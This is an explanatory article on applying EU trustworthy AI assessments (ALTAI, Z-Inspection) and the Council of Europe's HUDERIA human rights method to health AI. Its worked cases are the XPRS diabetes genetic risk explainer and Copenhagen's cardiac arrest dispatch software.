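# Combining a Trustworthy AI Assessment with a Human Rights Impact Assessment for Health AI

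## A diabetes risk tool and the two ways of assessing it

A trustworthy AI assessment and a human rights impact assessment are structured ways to examine an AI system for the harm it might do and the safeguards it needs. Organisations can use either on health AI, meaning AI systems that inform decisions about people's health. The trustworthy AI assessment grew out of ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Union in 2019. The human rights impact assessment comes from international human rights law and efforts to apply its standards to companies.

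Suppose a research team has a working prototype of a diabetes risk tool and has to choose between two ways of assessing it. In a trustworthy AI assessment, the assessors start from the system and use seven requirements, such as transparency and human oversight, to judge whether it is lawful, ethical and robust. In a human rights impact assessment, they start from people and ask whose legally recognised rights the system could affect, how badly, and who has to do something about it. The two overlap a good deal, and a tool that works poorly for a minority, for example, would be a problem in either.

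*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of assessment applied to XPRS (eXplainable PRS), software from Seoul National University that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. The team used Z-Inspection, a process for trustworthy AI assessment, and piloted HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This is a single, early-stage case. Many of the assessors' concerns stem from what the tool computes and whose data it uses.

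### Polygenic risk scores

*Real-World Utility of GWAS-Based Diabetes Mellitus Panel Testing* reports that 12.5% of people aged 19 or over in South Korea had diabetes in 2022. Type 2 diabetes, the most common form, has a strong genetic component, which usually comes from hundreds or thousands of genetic variants that each shift the risk slightly, rather than from a single faulty gene. A variant is a place in the genome where people differ. Most variants are differences in one letter of DNA, called single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs). Because people inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, a person normally carries zero, one or two copies of any given version of a variant.

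To find out how much each variant matters, researchers run a genome-wide association study. They compare the DNA of many people who have the disease with that of many who do not, and estimate an effect size for each variant. A polygenic risk score is then a weighted sum, as Euesden, Lewis and O'Reilly explain in *PRSice* (2014):

PRS = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Here x is the number of copies a person carries of a variant, β is that variant's effect size, and m is the number of variants. *Polygenic Risk Score Implementation into Clinical Practice for Primary Prevention* points out that some variants lower the risk. Those variants have a negative β.

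For example, a score might use only three variants, with invented numbers here. Variant A has an effect size of 0.30 and the person carries two copies. Variant B has an effect size of 0.10 and the person carries one. Variant C is protective, with an effect size of −0.20, and the person carries none. The score is 0.30 × 2 + 0.10 × 1 − 0.20 × 0 = 0.70.

A score of 0.70 is informative only when compared with other people's scores, and it is not a probability of getting diabetes. If people in this invented population carry on average 0.8 copies of A, 1.2 of B and 0.5 of C, the average score is 0.24 + 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.26, so this person is 0.44 above average. With three variants, it is easy to see why. Kim and Lee (2025) note in *XPRS*, the paper that introduced the software, that real scores can contain hundreds of thousands or even millions of variants. A doctor who sees only the total cannot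 tell which variants made it high or low.

### Splitting the score with Shapley values

XPRS handles this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payout among players according to what each contributed. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used Shapley values to build SHAP, a general method for explaining model predictions. The model's inputs (here, the variants) are the players, and the payout is the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction.

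The calculation works like this. An observer who knows nothing about the person can only guess the population average, 0.26. Now reveal the variants one at a time, and note how far each one moves the expected score. A variant's Shapley value is its average movement over every possible order of revealing them. With three variants there are six orders. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write out the three-player case in full, and for variant A it reads:

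φ(A) = ⅓ [v(ABC) − v(BC)] + ⅙ [v(AB) − v(B)] + ⅙ [v(AC) − v(C)] + ⅓ [v(A) − v(none)]

where v(BC), for instance, is the expected score for an observer who knows only B and C. With the invented numbers, and assuming that the variants are independent of one another, this becomes:

φ(A) = ⅓ (0.70 − 0.34) + ⅙ (0.60 − 0.24) + ⅙ (0.72 − 0.36) + ⅓ (0.62 − 0.26) = 0.36

Every bracket equals 0.36, which is no accident. The score is a plain sum, so learning about A moves the expectation by the same amount whatever the observer already knows. Aas and colleagues prove the general result for a linear model with independent inputs:

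φⱼ = βⱼ × (xⱼ − population average of xⱼ)

A variant's contribution is its effect size times the difference between the person's number of copies and the average person's. This shortcut makes the method usable for genetics, because the number of combinations doubles with every input, and Aas and colleagues regard the exact calculation as intractable beyond about ten inputs.

| Variant (invented) | Effect size | Copies carried | Average copies | Shapley value |
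|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 2 | 0.8 | +0.36 |
| B | 0.10 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.02 |
| C | −0.20 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| Total | | | | +0.44 |

The total is exactly the difference between the person's score and the average. Variant B raises risk and the person carries one copy, but its value is slightly negative because the population average is 1.2 copies. Not carrying variant C raises the person's score, because C is protective and the average person has some of that protection. A doctor could correctly tell the patient "you carry a gene that raises your risk" about A, but not about C.

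The independence condition can fail because variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. Aas and colleagues warn that explanations can be very wrong when inputs are dependent, even for a linear model. How much this matters depends on which version of the Shapley value one wants. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes an "interventional" version, which ignores the correlations and for which the shortcut always holds, from an "observational" version, for which the shortcut holds only under independence. In the observational version, a variant with an effect size of zero can still receive credit because it is correlated with a variant that has an effect.

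The damage is probably limited for XPRS, because the program adds up the effects of variants by gene or region. If all the variants that are inherited together fall into one region, the region's total is the same in both versions, and only how that total is divided among the variants is uncertain. So there is more reason to trust a claim about a region than one about a single variant within it.

### What XPRS takes in and what it shows

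XPRS needs three input files. The first contains genotypes, which show the variants people carry. The second, the scoring file, contains the effect sizes from an existing polygenic risk score. The third lists genes that earlier association studies have linked to the disease. Kim and Lee require that the people in the genotype file share one ancestry or, for a single patient, that the reference population match the patient's ancestry.

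The program first assigns variants to genes, by default within a window of 200,000 DNA letters, and then adds links from data on how variants affect distant genes. One variant can be assigned to several genes, so XPRS merges genes with overlapping sets of variants into regions. For each gene or region, it computes a contribution score and subtracts the population's mean. The result, which Kim and Lee call the attributed value, is the SHAP value for a linear model. In the invented example, if A and B belonged to the same gene, its attributed value would be 0.36 − 0.02 = 0.34.

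Kim and Lee's published formula for single variants subtracts the variant's frequency in the population, not the average number of copies, which is twice the frequency. If the program counts copies as zero, one or two, variant B would get 0.10 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.04 instead of its Shapley value of −0.02, so it would seem to raise the score when it actually lowers it relative to the average. The gene-level values don't have this problem, because subtracting the mean removes any constant offset.

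The user sees these results as plots. A density plot shows where the person's score falls within the population. A Manhattan plot, named for its skyline-like columns of dots, shows the genes along the genome, with the ten highest contributions in red and the ten lowest in blue. A third plot, modelled on the genetics tool LocusZoom, shows the variants within one gene.

Kim and Lee demonstrate the program on 503 East Asian genomes from a public research collection. One person has a diabetes score in the top 2%, and the program assigns the largest value to CDKAL1, a gene with a well-known link to the disease. The person's score would be 0.028 lower if that gene made an average contribution. Another person has a score far below average, and the gene KCNQ1 lowers it the most. These values explain the scores, but they do not show that CDKAL1 will cause the first person's diabetes, and they can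 be no better than the scores themselves.

### The score behind the tool, and how ready it is

The polygenic risk score that XPRS takes in as a file was trained on large Korean and Japanese cohorts, though Beuthan and colleagues describe XPRS itself as trained on them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The clinical relevance of a polygenic risk score for type 2 diabetes*, built the score from 269,487 samples, combining part of the Korean Genome and Epidemiology Study with Biobank Japan. They tuned it on another 8,105 Koreans and tested it on 5,490 more, whom the Korean study had followed with repeated examinations from 2001 to 2016.

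The score does separate people by risk. At the start of the study, 32.2% of those in the top tenth of scores had diabetes, against 3.6% in the bottom tenth. Among people who did not yet have it, the top tenth developed diabetes at 1.91 times the rate of the middle 80%. But a doctor would want to know how much the score adds to things that are easier to measure. Kim and colleagues tested this with the C-index, roughly the share of pairs of people whom a model ranks in the right order of risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Adding the genetic score to age and sex raised the index from 0.567 to 0.623. When the model also included family history, weight, blood pressure, smoking and blood fats, the score brought a smaller, modest gain, from 0.656 to 0.684. They conclude that the score could supplement the usual risk factors but not replace them.

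They also checked the score on 1,503 people in the UK Biobank and found a similar pattern, but these people were also of East Asian ancestry, so the check provides little evidence about people of other ancestries. Performance can also vary with factors other than ancestry. *Polygenic risk score for type 2 diabetes shows context-dependent effects across populations*, a study of a different score in some 880,000 people, reports better performance in those who were younger, male, not overweight and free of high blood pressure.

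Beuthan and colleagues say that the score is meant mainly for screening populations. In the clinic, a doctor could use XPRS to explain to a patient why their genetic risk is high, to suggest more frequent glucose tests, a lifestyle programme or earlier medication, and to plan closer follow-up. None of this has happened yet. The technical experts on the assessment team judged the tool not yet ready for clinical use. They put it at technology readiness level 5 to 6 out of 9, which means roughly a prototype that works in a realistic setting. Nobody had tested whether doctors explain genetic risk better with XPRS than without it.

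### Rights, duties and the people affected

A human right is a claim that every person has by being human, whatever their nationality, sex, religion or other status. The United Nations guide *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012) traces the idea to dignity, and treaties give many of these rights the force of law. The person with the claim is the rights holder, and whoever has a duty to that person is a duty-bearer. The Open University, following the philosopher Henry Shue, distinguishes three duties a duty-bearer may have: not to deprive people of what they need, to protect them from others who would, and to help those who have already lost it.

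The legal duties fall mainly on States, which must respect, protect and fulfil the rights in the treaties they ratify. Human rights treaties generally place no direct legal obligations on companies, and what a court can require of them depends largely on national law. Companies still have a responsibility to respect human rights, which the UN guide treats as an expected standard of conduct. In the case of XPRS, a patient whose genome the tool processes is a rights holder, with rights to health and privacy among others. The Korean State is the main duty-bearer, and a firm that sold the tool would have a responsibility to respect the patient's rights.

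An affected person is anyone whose rights or interests the system may touch, whether or not they use it. With XPRS, the user is a doctor, and the patient may never see the screen. A sister who shares many of the patient's genetic variants could learn something about her own risk without having asked. The UN guide uses the term "adverse human rights impact" when people like these lose some of their ability to enjoy a right. It also treats human rights risks as risks to people, separate from any lawsuits or bad press the company may face. This distinction is easy to lose in a company's risk register.

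### Where the two assessments come from

The trustworthy AI assessment is based on the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission. Beuthan and colleagues summarise trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social setting. The guidelines set out four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), and the seven requirements put these into a form that can be checked. Human rights were part of the framework from the beginning, since the expert group derived its principles from fundamental rights and included effects on those rights as a sub-item under human agency and oversight. However, the framework covers the law in little detail. It is reasonable to assess a Korean tool against the European guidelines because Korea's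 science ministry drew explicitly on them for its own national AI ethics guidelines of 2020, and the assessors found no real conflict between the two.

The human rights impact assessment owes much of its present form to the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative, developed the principles over six years of research and consultation, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011. They rest on three pillars: the State's duty to protect people against abuse by third parties, including companies; the company's responsibility to respect human rights; and access to remedy for victims. The principles create no new legal obligations, but they call for companies to carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of identifying and addressing the harm their activities cause or might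 cause. According to Altiorem's summary of the principles, this includes assessing actual and potential impacts in consultation with the groups who may suffer them. Both public bodies and companies can use HUDERIA, which applies much of the same vocabulary to AI systems.

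## What a trustworthy AI assessment asks and how it is carried out

### Three components, four principles and seven requirements

The EU expert group defined trustworthy AI in three layers, starting with three components (lawful, ethical and robust), followed by four principles (autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and seven requirements. According to the European Commission's official summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a lawful system complies with all applicable laws and regulations. Explicability means roughly that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given result.

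The expert group divides each requirement into sub-requirements. The website of its questionnaire, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, lists all of them except stakeholder participation, which falls under the fairness requirement.

| Requirement | Sub-requirements | What it means for a clinical tool |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights; human agency; human oversight | Does the doctor understand the output well enough to disagree with it, and is she free to do so? |
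| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack and security; fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; reliability and reproducibility | How often is the tool wrong, and what does the clinic do when it fails? |
| Privacy and data governance | Protection of privacy; sound, good-quality data; control over who has access | Who can open a patient's file, and are the data good enough for the purpose? |
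| Transparency | Traceability; explainability; communication | Can the doctor see what lies behind a result, and does the patient know that software played a part? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias; accessibility and universal design; stakeholder participation | Does the tool work equally well for patients of another sex, ancestry or language, and did anyone consult them? |
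| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability and environmental friendliness; social impact; society and democracy | What happens to clinicians' skills, to the rest of the health service and to energy use? |
| Accountability | Auditability; minimisation and reporting of negative impact; trade-offs; redress | Can an outsider inspect the tool, and where does an injured patient turn? |

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the expert group's questionnaire, describes three forms of human oversight. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human on the loop can intervene while developers design the system and then monitors it in operation. A human in command decides when and how to use the system, or whether to use it at all. A doctor who studies each XPRS plot before talking to the patient is in the loop, while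 a hospital is in command when it refuses to run XPRS on patients whose ancestry differs from the reference population.

The requirements overlap. If XPRS works badly for a patient of another ancestry, that is a problem of both accuracy and unfair bias. The requirements can also conflict, since a hospital may need more personal data to find out whether a tool is biased. PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, guidance from an EU-funded project on the ethics and law of information technology, reproduces the guidelines' rule for such conflicts. Those responsible should acknowledge the trade-off, evaluate its risk to ethical principles, and document the decision. If they find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form". This is about as close as the guidelines come to a veto, and the system's owner would normally be the one to use it.

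The guidelines have weaknesses besides their thin coverage of the law. In *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) object that the requirements have no fixed meaning in a particular field such as medicine, and that the expert group offers mainly a static checklist for systems that change over time.

### ALTAI, a questionnaire for the owner

ALTAI and Z-Inspection are two ways of applying the requirements that people often confuse. ALTAI is a questionnaire that the organisation fills in about its own system. In Z-Inspection, a team of experts from several disciplines examines the system together with the organisation. Both count as self-assessment, but they produce very different evidence.

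The expert group published ALTAI on 17 July 2020, after a pilot that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) reports that more than 350 stakeholders took part. The group recommends that a multidisciplinary team complete the list, with members such as developers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers. Its examples don't include patients, though one question is about including the widest possible range of stakeholders in design. The group also advises organisations to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before completing the list.

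Most questions come in pairs, with one about a possible problem and another about what the organisation has done to prevent it. Under human agency, for example, the owner must consider whether users might over-rely on the system and whether the organisation has procedures to prevent this. The developers of XPRS might well answer yes to the first question, because a doctor could mistake a colourful plot of genes for an explanation of the disease when it only explains the score. If they also answered yes to the second, they would not have to show that the procedure works or that any doctor follows it. The High-Level Expert Group on AI explicitly declines to guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements.

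The sub-requirements in ALTAI differ slightly from those of 2019. Fundamental rights have moved to the separate assessment that should come first. Impact on work and skills now has its own heading, and accountability has only two sub-requirements, auditability and risk management. Two teams that both claim to use "the EU requirements" may therefore have worked from different lists, which matters when comparing their assessments.

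### What health projects learned from using it

The most detailed account of ALTAI in health care is *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023), which covers SHAPES, an EU project that tested technology for people over 60. The researchers invited all seven SHAPES pilots to take part, and three met the conditions, which included ethics approval. One pilot used a smart mirror and fall sensors to support people with cognitive decline at home. Another tracked people's movements by camera during rehabilitation exercises, and the third monitored the health of people with chronic diseases while they travelled. Each pilot's leader filled in the online version of ALTAI, and the researchers then discussed the results with the teams in three workshops.

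The online tool has blue and red questions. It generates recommendations from the answers to the blue questions. For the red questions, the owner rates the system's compliance from 0 (non-existing) to 4 (fully adequate). At the end, the tool produces a list of recommendations and a diagram with a score for each requirement.

Fairness drew by far the most recommendations, 43, of which 17 went to at least two pilots. Societal and environmental well-being drew 11. One of these, given to all three pilots, was to reduce their environmental impact and enter contests for AI solutions to environmental problems, which seems poorly suited to a fall sensor. On technical robustness, one pilot received five recommendations and the other two received none. Yet robustness scored worst of the seven requirements, and transparency scored best. Rajamäki and colleagues could not fully explain the scores because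 the tool's developers had not published how each answer contributes to them. The 43 recommendations on fairness may partly reflect how many questions ALTAI has about fairness, so they are weak evidence that it was the pilots' main problem.

The participants found the ALTAI tool easy to use but its recommendations long, repetitive and hard to apply. They also criticised it for not considering how risky a system is. It treats a system that reminds people to exercise much like one that detects falls. Rajamäki and colleagues wrote their own, clearer list, which still has about fifty entries. Only three people completed the questionnaire, and all three led the projects they were assessing, so the study shows more about how usable ALTAI is than about how trustworthy the technology is.

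A more recent case is relevant to deciding who should fill in the questionnaire. Saad, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be*, used ALTAI in AI-PROGNOSIS, a European project on predicting the risk and course of Parkinson's disease. Ten of the project's developers and data scientists rated the importance of each sub-requirement from 1 (low) to 3 (high), or 0 if it was unrelated to the project. Converted back to that scale, the highest-rated group of sub-requirements, which included accuracy and privacy, averaged between about 2.1 and 2.5. Impact on society or democracy averaged 1.4. Environmental well-being scored zero, which means that all ten participants rated it unrelated to the project, because the averages leave out individual zeros.

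Saad and colleagues call this a case study, not a validation of ALTAI. They surveyed no patients, carers or clinicians, who might have had different priorities. Still, the checklist seems to have been useful for the items the developers cared least about, because the project went on to monitor its use of computing resources anyway. The team also found a conflict between protecting data and checking for bias, which a questionnaire can record but not resolve. Data protection law and ethics reviews prohibited or discouraged collecting data on race, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, so the team could only partly check for bias.

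### Z-Inspection on the Copenhagen emergency line

Zicari and colleagues began work on Z-Inspection in late 2018, and one of their best-documented cases is a system used on Copenhagen's emergency line. When someone's heart stops outside hospital, the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% with every minute without resuscitation. A dispatcher can talk a bystander through chest compressions, but only after recognising the cardiac arrest, and Copenhagen's dispatchers were missing about a quarter of them. A team at the emergency service, led by Stig Nikolaj Blomberg, worked with a start-up on software to help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests, and the service put it into use in autumn 2020.

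The software uses a neural network to convert the audio of a call into text. A second model classifies the text, and if it finds signs of cardiac arrest, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher may act on it or ignore it. Blomberg told the assessors, for example, that the alert goes off if the caller confirms that the patient is unconscious and then mentions blue lips. An earlier version also used background sounds, including gasping, a valuable sign that often follows cardiac arrest. But passing buses and scraping chairs sounded similar enough to cause many false alarms, so the developers restricted the software to words.

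Z-Inspection has three phases, called set-up, assess and resolve. Following one issue through them shows what each phase contributes. The issue is the software's trouble with callers who do not speak standard Danish.

In the set-up phase, the team checks for conflicts of interest, recruits experts and decides what the assessment will cover. About 30 people worked on the Copenhagen case, among them clinicians, philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists. They excluded the start-up because of its commercial interest, so they never saw the details of the model. Blomberg, however, took part and co-wrote the published assessment. The team included the people and organisations around the software in the assessment but left out a full legal review. This wide scope revealed the language problem, which an assessment of the software alone could have missed by measuring only average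 accuracy.

The assess phase starts with socio-technical scenarios. The team described a call in which a patient lies lifeless, a spouse dials 112 and the dispatcher asks questions while the software analyses the conversation. They then listed everyone with a stake in the call and what each wants. For example, the caller needs instructions that are easy to follow, and the family wants to know afterwards that nobody made a mistake. In one workshop, the team learned that the software missed more cardiac arrests when callers spoke no Danish, had a heavy dialect or were not in the same room as the patient. A plausible cause of the language problem is that a language model built for Danish matches English speech to Danish words. Dispatchers who speak English or German can do better than the software on such calls.

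The team then compares the owner's claims with the evidence. The developers expected the software to detect cardiac arrest faster and more reliably than dispatchers, and the team could examine two studies on this. The evidence on the language problem was thinner. Zicari and colleagues give no error rates by language, and they say both that the developers trained the system only on Danish data and that Swedish and English speakers were "well represented", which is hard to reconcile. In their version of the process, formal verification comes after the mapping, and they left it for a later publication. They planned to verify claims with Claims, Arguments, Evidence, a method from aviation and nuclear safety in which each claim needs an explicit argument and supporting evidence. They also planned to use ALTAI's online tool and adapt its generic advice, so the two instruments can be used together.

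To keep one person's view from dominating, the experts split into four groups: one for ethics, one for law and health care, one for health care alone, and one for machine learning. Each group worked independently and described the issues in free text, which lets a paramedic or a cardiologist raise a concern without first learning the vocabulary of AI ethics. The language problem, for example, became an issue called "Fairness in the Training Data", with a short explanation that the data probably did not cover differences in language, accent and voice well enough, which could lead to unfair outcomes.

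Next, the groups mapped each issue to the guidelines' fixed vocabulary. They placed the language problem under the principle of fairness, then under the requirement of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, and finally under avoidance of unfair bias. At a consensus workshop, the four groups merged their results into ten issues and nine tensions. The language problem was also listed as one of the nine, a tension between fairness and accuracy, because software that is accurate on average may still discriminate against a minority.

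In the resolve phase, the team makes recommendations. For this issue, it recommended that the emergency service either retrain the system on calls that better represent the population, including dialects and non-native speakers, or warn dispatchers when a call falls outside what the system has learned to handle. The warning would be quicker to introduce, but it would leave those callers without the software's help.

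### The trial, the tensions and the advice

The two studies of the system's performance support different conclusions. In a retrospective study of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 were cardiac arrests eligible for analysis, the software recognised an arrest after a median of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for dispatchers. It also raised more false alarms. Only 20.9% of its alerts were correct, compared with 33.0% for dispatchers. The developers had accepted this because they considered a missed cardiac arrest much worse than an unnecessary alert.

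The later study, a randomised trial of 5,242 calls, ran from September 2018 to January 2020. Dispatchers saw the software's alerts in some calls but not in others, and when they saw one, they were to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. Zicari and colleagues report that the software recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did alone, but that dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more than those who did not. The emergency service began using the system before the trial's results appeared. The trial did not measure survival, which Blomberg's team told the assessors would have required several centres or about eight years.

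This case shows why a trustworthy AI assessment has to cover more than the model. The software worked, but dispatchers did no better with it. The assessors suggested that dispatchers may have distrusted an alert that came without reasons, grown tired of false alarms, or overlooked the alert because it was too easy to miss. These remained hypotheses, yet in their first recommendation the assessors wrote as if distrust had affected the trial's outcome. They proposed using SHAP, the method behind XPRS, to show dispatchers which words triggered an alert. This might help, but a dispatcher has only seconds to read an explanation, compared with several minutes for a doctor discussing diabetes risk.

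The hardest tension, between the dispatcher's autonomy and accuracy, was over whether dispatchers should have to follow the software's alerts. Zicari and colleagues set out the case for requiring it. A missed cardiac arrest is equally deadly whether the software or the dispatcher missed it, so if the software catches more of them, more people will die if dispatchers can ignore it. But most alerts are false, and each false one may send an ambulance away from someone who needs it. Dispatchers could also lose skills if they merely carried out the software's instructions. The assessors did not settle the question, and they could not settle it from the trial, because no dispatcher in it had to follow an alert.

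The assessors sorted the tensions into three kinds. A true dilemma would arise for any AI system facing the same problem, a dilemma in practice comes from the features of the particular system, and a false dilemma has a known technical solution. They classed eight of the nine tensions as true dilemmas, including the one between fairness and accuracy. Calling that one a true dilemma seems too generous to the developers. If training on calls from dialect speakers would make the software work better for them without making it worse for others, as the assessors' own recommendation implies, the conflict comes from this system's training data and is a dilemma in practice. The classification matters because an owner can respond to a dilemma in practice by collecting more data, but can only choose a trade-off and explain it when the dilemma is true.

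The other recommendations were to involve potential patients and callers in redesigning the system, to study how the dispatchers' questions affect the software's accuracy, and to ask the Danish authorities whether the system, which was not certified at the time, needed certification as a medical device. The dispatchers had helped to design the alert, but callers and patients had not, on the grounds that the patients were clinically dead and the callers never saw the screen. But potential patients and callers are easy enough to find, and they have an interest in how the system works.

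### When two experts map the same issue differently

Suppose an engineer maps the language problem to technical robustness, because the model fails on speech unlike its training data. A lawyer maps it to fairness, because the failures affect people who already have difficulty getting help in Danish. Both have good reasons, and Z-Inspection has no rule for choosing between them. The experts discuss the mapping until they agree, and can assign an issue to more than one requirement.

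In one sense, the disagreement over which requirement an issue belongs under hardly matters, because Z-Inspection has no pass mark for each requirement. Moving an issue from robustness to fairness can't make a system fail on fairness, and the issue and its description stay the same under either heading.

But the heading can influence what the owner measures and when the owner considers the problem solved. In an invented example of 1,000 cardiac arrests, 900 callers speak standard Danish and 100 do not. The software detects 90% of cases in the first group and 50% in the second, for a total of 860, or 86%. The developers then improve its Danish, which raises detection in the larger group to 93% and the total to 887. An engineer who looks at the overall detection rate sees progress, while a lawyer sees that the gap between the groups has grown from 40 to 43 percentage points. If the experts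 agree on "robustness" to save time, they may overlook the lawyer's concern. It would be safer to record both mappings, with the reason for each and the test that would show whether the problem is solved.

Disagreements of this kind are common in larger assessments. *Z-Inspection®*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, includes a case in which the team assessed software that scores lung damage in X-rays of COVID-19 patients. More than 40 experts took part and described over 50 issues. The team tried to merge duplicates by sorting the issues by requirement, but different groups had put similar issues under very different requirements. It instead used a language-processing tool to group the descriptions by similarity of meaning, and experts then agreed on the final list. Because similar issues can be filed under different requirements, the number under each reveals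 little about a system, and comparing two systems by these counts would be a mistake.

Zicari and colleagues say that their experts could have discussed the Copenhagen case indefinitely, and that they forced agreement by having everyone write short descriptions and map them to the guidelines. They accept that this lost some ethical nuance. They do not report how often the four groups disagreed before the workshop, so it is hard to know whether another team would have arrived at the same ten issues.

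Even full agreement on the mapping would not be a verdict on the system. DataEthics.eu's *How to use the EU's trustworthy AI guidelines in practice* explains that the Copenhagen assessment neither certified the system nor declared it unethical. The assessors gave the emergency service a list of issues and recommendations but had no power to make it act on them.

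## What a human rights impact assessment asks and how it is carried out

### What makes it a human rights assessment

A human rights impact assessment examines how a system could affect people's legal rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. The assessors ask whose right the system could restrict and which legal provision protects it. The Copenhagen emergency service was free to ignore its assessors' advice, but a hospital has less freedom over its patients' rights, because they exist in law whether or not anyone assesses the hospital's software.

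HUDERIA comes from the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) lists seventeen areas of concern, with relevant treaty articles for each. For privacy, these include Article 17 of the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Each article applies only to states that are parties to its treaty. South Korea is a party to the UN covenant but not to the European Convention, so assessments of XPRS in Seoul and Berlin would rest partly on different provisions, even if the harm were identical.

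The assessors also judge severity from the perspective of the person harmed. If 200 patient records leak, the HUDERIA rating depends on what happens to those patients and whether some would suffer more than others, even if the leak costs the hospital little.

One reason to involve the people affected is that they know things about the consequences that assessors may not. *A framework for AI systems that truly serve the communities they affect*, guidance from the European non-profit law centre ECNL, goes further and treats meaningful consultation with those most affected as necessary for identifying or addressing harm properly.

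Finally, a person whose rights have been violated is entitled to redress. The EU guidelines also cover redress, as one sub-requirement of accountability, but in a human rights assessment it follows from the idea of a right. The assessors therefore have to consider what a patient could do if the safeguards failed.

HUDERIA has four elements: context-based risk analysis (COBRA), stakeholder engagement, a risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. Organisations may change the order or use only some of the elements. This makes HUDERIA easy to combine with other methods, but also means that two organisations that report using it may have done very different amounts of work.

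### COBRA: the system and its surroundings

COBRA begins with scoping. The team describes the system's purpose and components, the setting in which people will use it, how far humans intervene, and what data it processes and was trained on. The team also lists the people the system may affect, notes what makes some of them more vulnerable, and drafts an outline of who is responsible for what. Much of this can come from existing documents, such as a business case or a project charter. For XPRS, the list of affected people would include patients, doctors and relatives, the Korean and Japanese people whose data went into the risk score, and patients of other ancestries, who would get either a less reliable score or none.

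Next, the team looks for risk factors, which are features of the system or its context that are associated with a higher chance of harm but don't necessarily cause it. Use in health care is a risk factor because mistakes there tend to have serious consequences. The Council of Europe sorts risk factors into three groups and provides a list of questions for each.

| Group | What the questions cover | What a team might note about XPRS |
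|---|---|---|
| Application context | Sector, existing regulation, number of people affected and for how long, past discrimination, children, environment | It is a health tool that could screen a whole population, and genetic results stay relevant for life |
| Design and development context | Alternatives to AI, technical maturity, security, quality of the data, bias, possible repurposing | It is a prototype, its effect sizes come from Koreans and Japanese, and genetic data can identify a person |
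| Deployment context | Privacy, training of operators, over-reliance, misuse, closeness to decisions | A doctor could mistake an explanation of the score for an explanation of the disease |

The questions come with examples that help a team judge size. A chatbot at a local charity with 60 employees counts as small, a health insurer's system covering about 1.2 million policyholders counts as large, and a digital identity platform for more than 50 million people counts as very large. A pilot of XPRS in one clinic would be near the bottom of this range, and a national screening programme using the same software would be near the top.

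To judge technical maturity, assessors check whether the design relies on validation techniques already used in the same sector for a similar purpose. XPRS meets this test only in part, because the mathematics of Shapley values is well understood but nobody has validated the plots as an aid in diabetes consultations. When there is no such precedent, the Council of Europe recommends compensating controls, such as closer human oversight, independent expert review or a carefully supervised pilot.

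The deployment questions also cover the people who operate the system. For example, a hospital could monitor its doctors through the software's logs or pressure them to follow the software's output. The list also includes a warning about "illusory" oversight, in which a human is nominally in charge but the system does most of the work. Oversight would be illusory if, for example, a doctor had eight minutes per patient and read out whatever the plot showed.

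The third step is to map the possible impacts. The team first determines whether the system operates close to decisions or actions that affect people. XPRS does, because its output could influence who gets more frequent glucose tests or earlier medication. The team then identifies the rights at stake, using a list that matches sectors such as health care to areas of concern, and describes how each impact would differ between groups. It should record benefits as well as harms, because a benefit can be discriminatory if only some groups receive it. If XPRS led to earlier treatment for patients of East Asian ancestry and did nothing for others in the same clinic, nobody would be worse off than before, but the difference could still raise an issue of equal treatment.

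### Triage and the zero questions

COBRA ends with triage, in which the team decides how much further work the system needs. The team can stop if the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, or would affect them only insignificantly. It can also stop if the use is incompatible with human rights, in which case the organisation should not build or deploy the system. Otherwise, the team continues and puts more effort into more serious risks.

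The Council of Europe sets no threshold for any of this and leaves the choice of method to the authorities or the project team. A light procedure for low-risk systems is sensible, since few hospitals would do a full assessment of software that sends appointment reminders. But leaving the choice open means the people who want to build a system may be the ones who decide whether it needs more scrutiny.

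To help with the decision, the method includes six "zero questions" about whether to build or deploy the system at all:

- Is AI appropriate for this problem, or would existing technologies and processes do better?
- How far will the system meet the needs and expectations of the organisation that deploys it?
- Will its effects be equitable across the groups concerned?
- Are the available data good and representative enough for it to be effective, safe and reasonably free of harmful bias?
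- Does the organisation have the people and resources to control the risks?
- How might people misuse the system or use it beyond its purpose?

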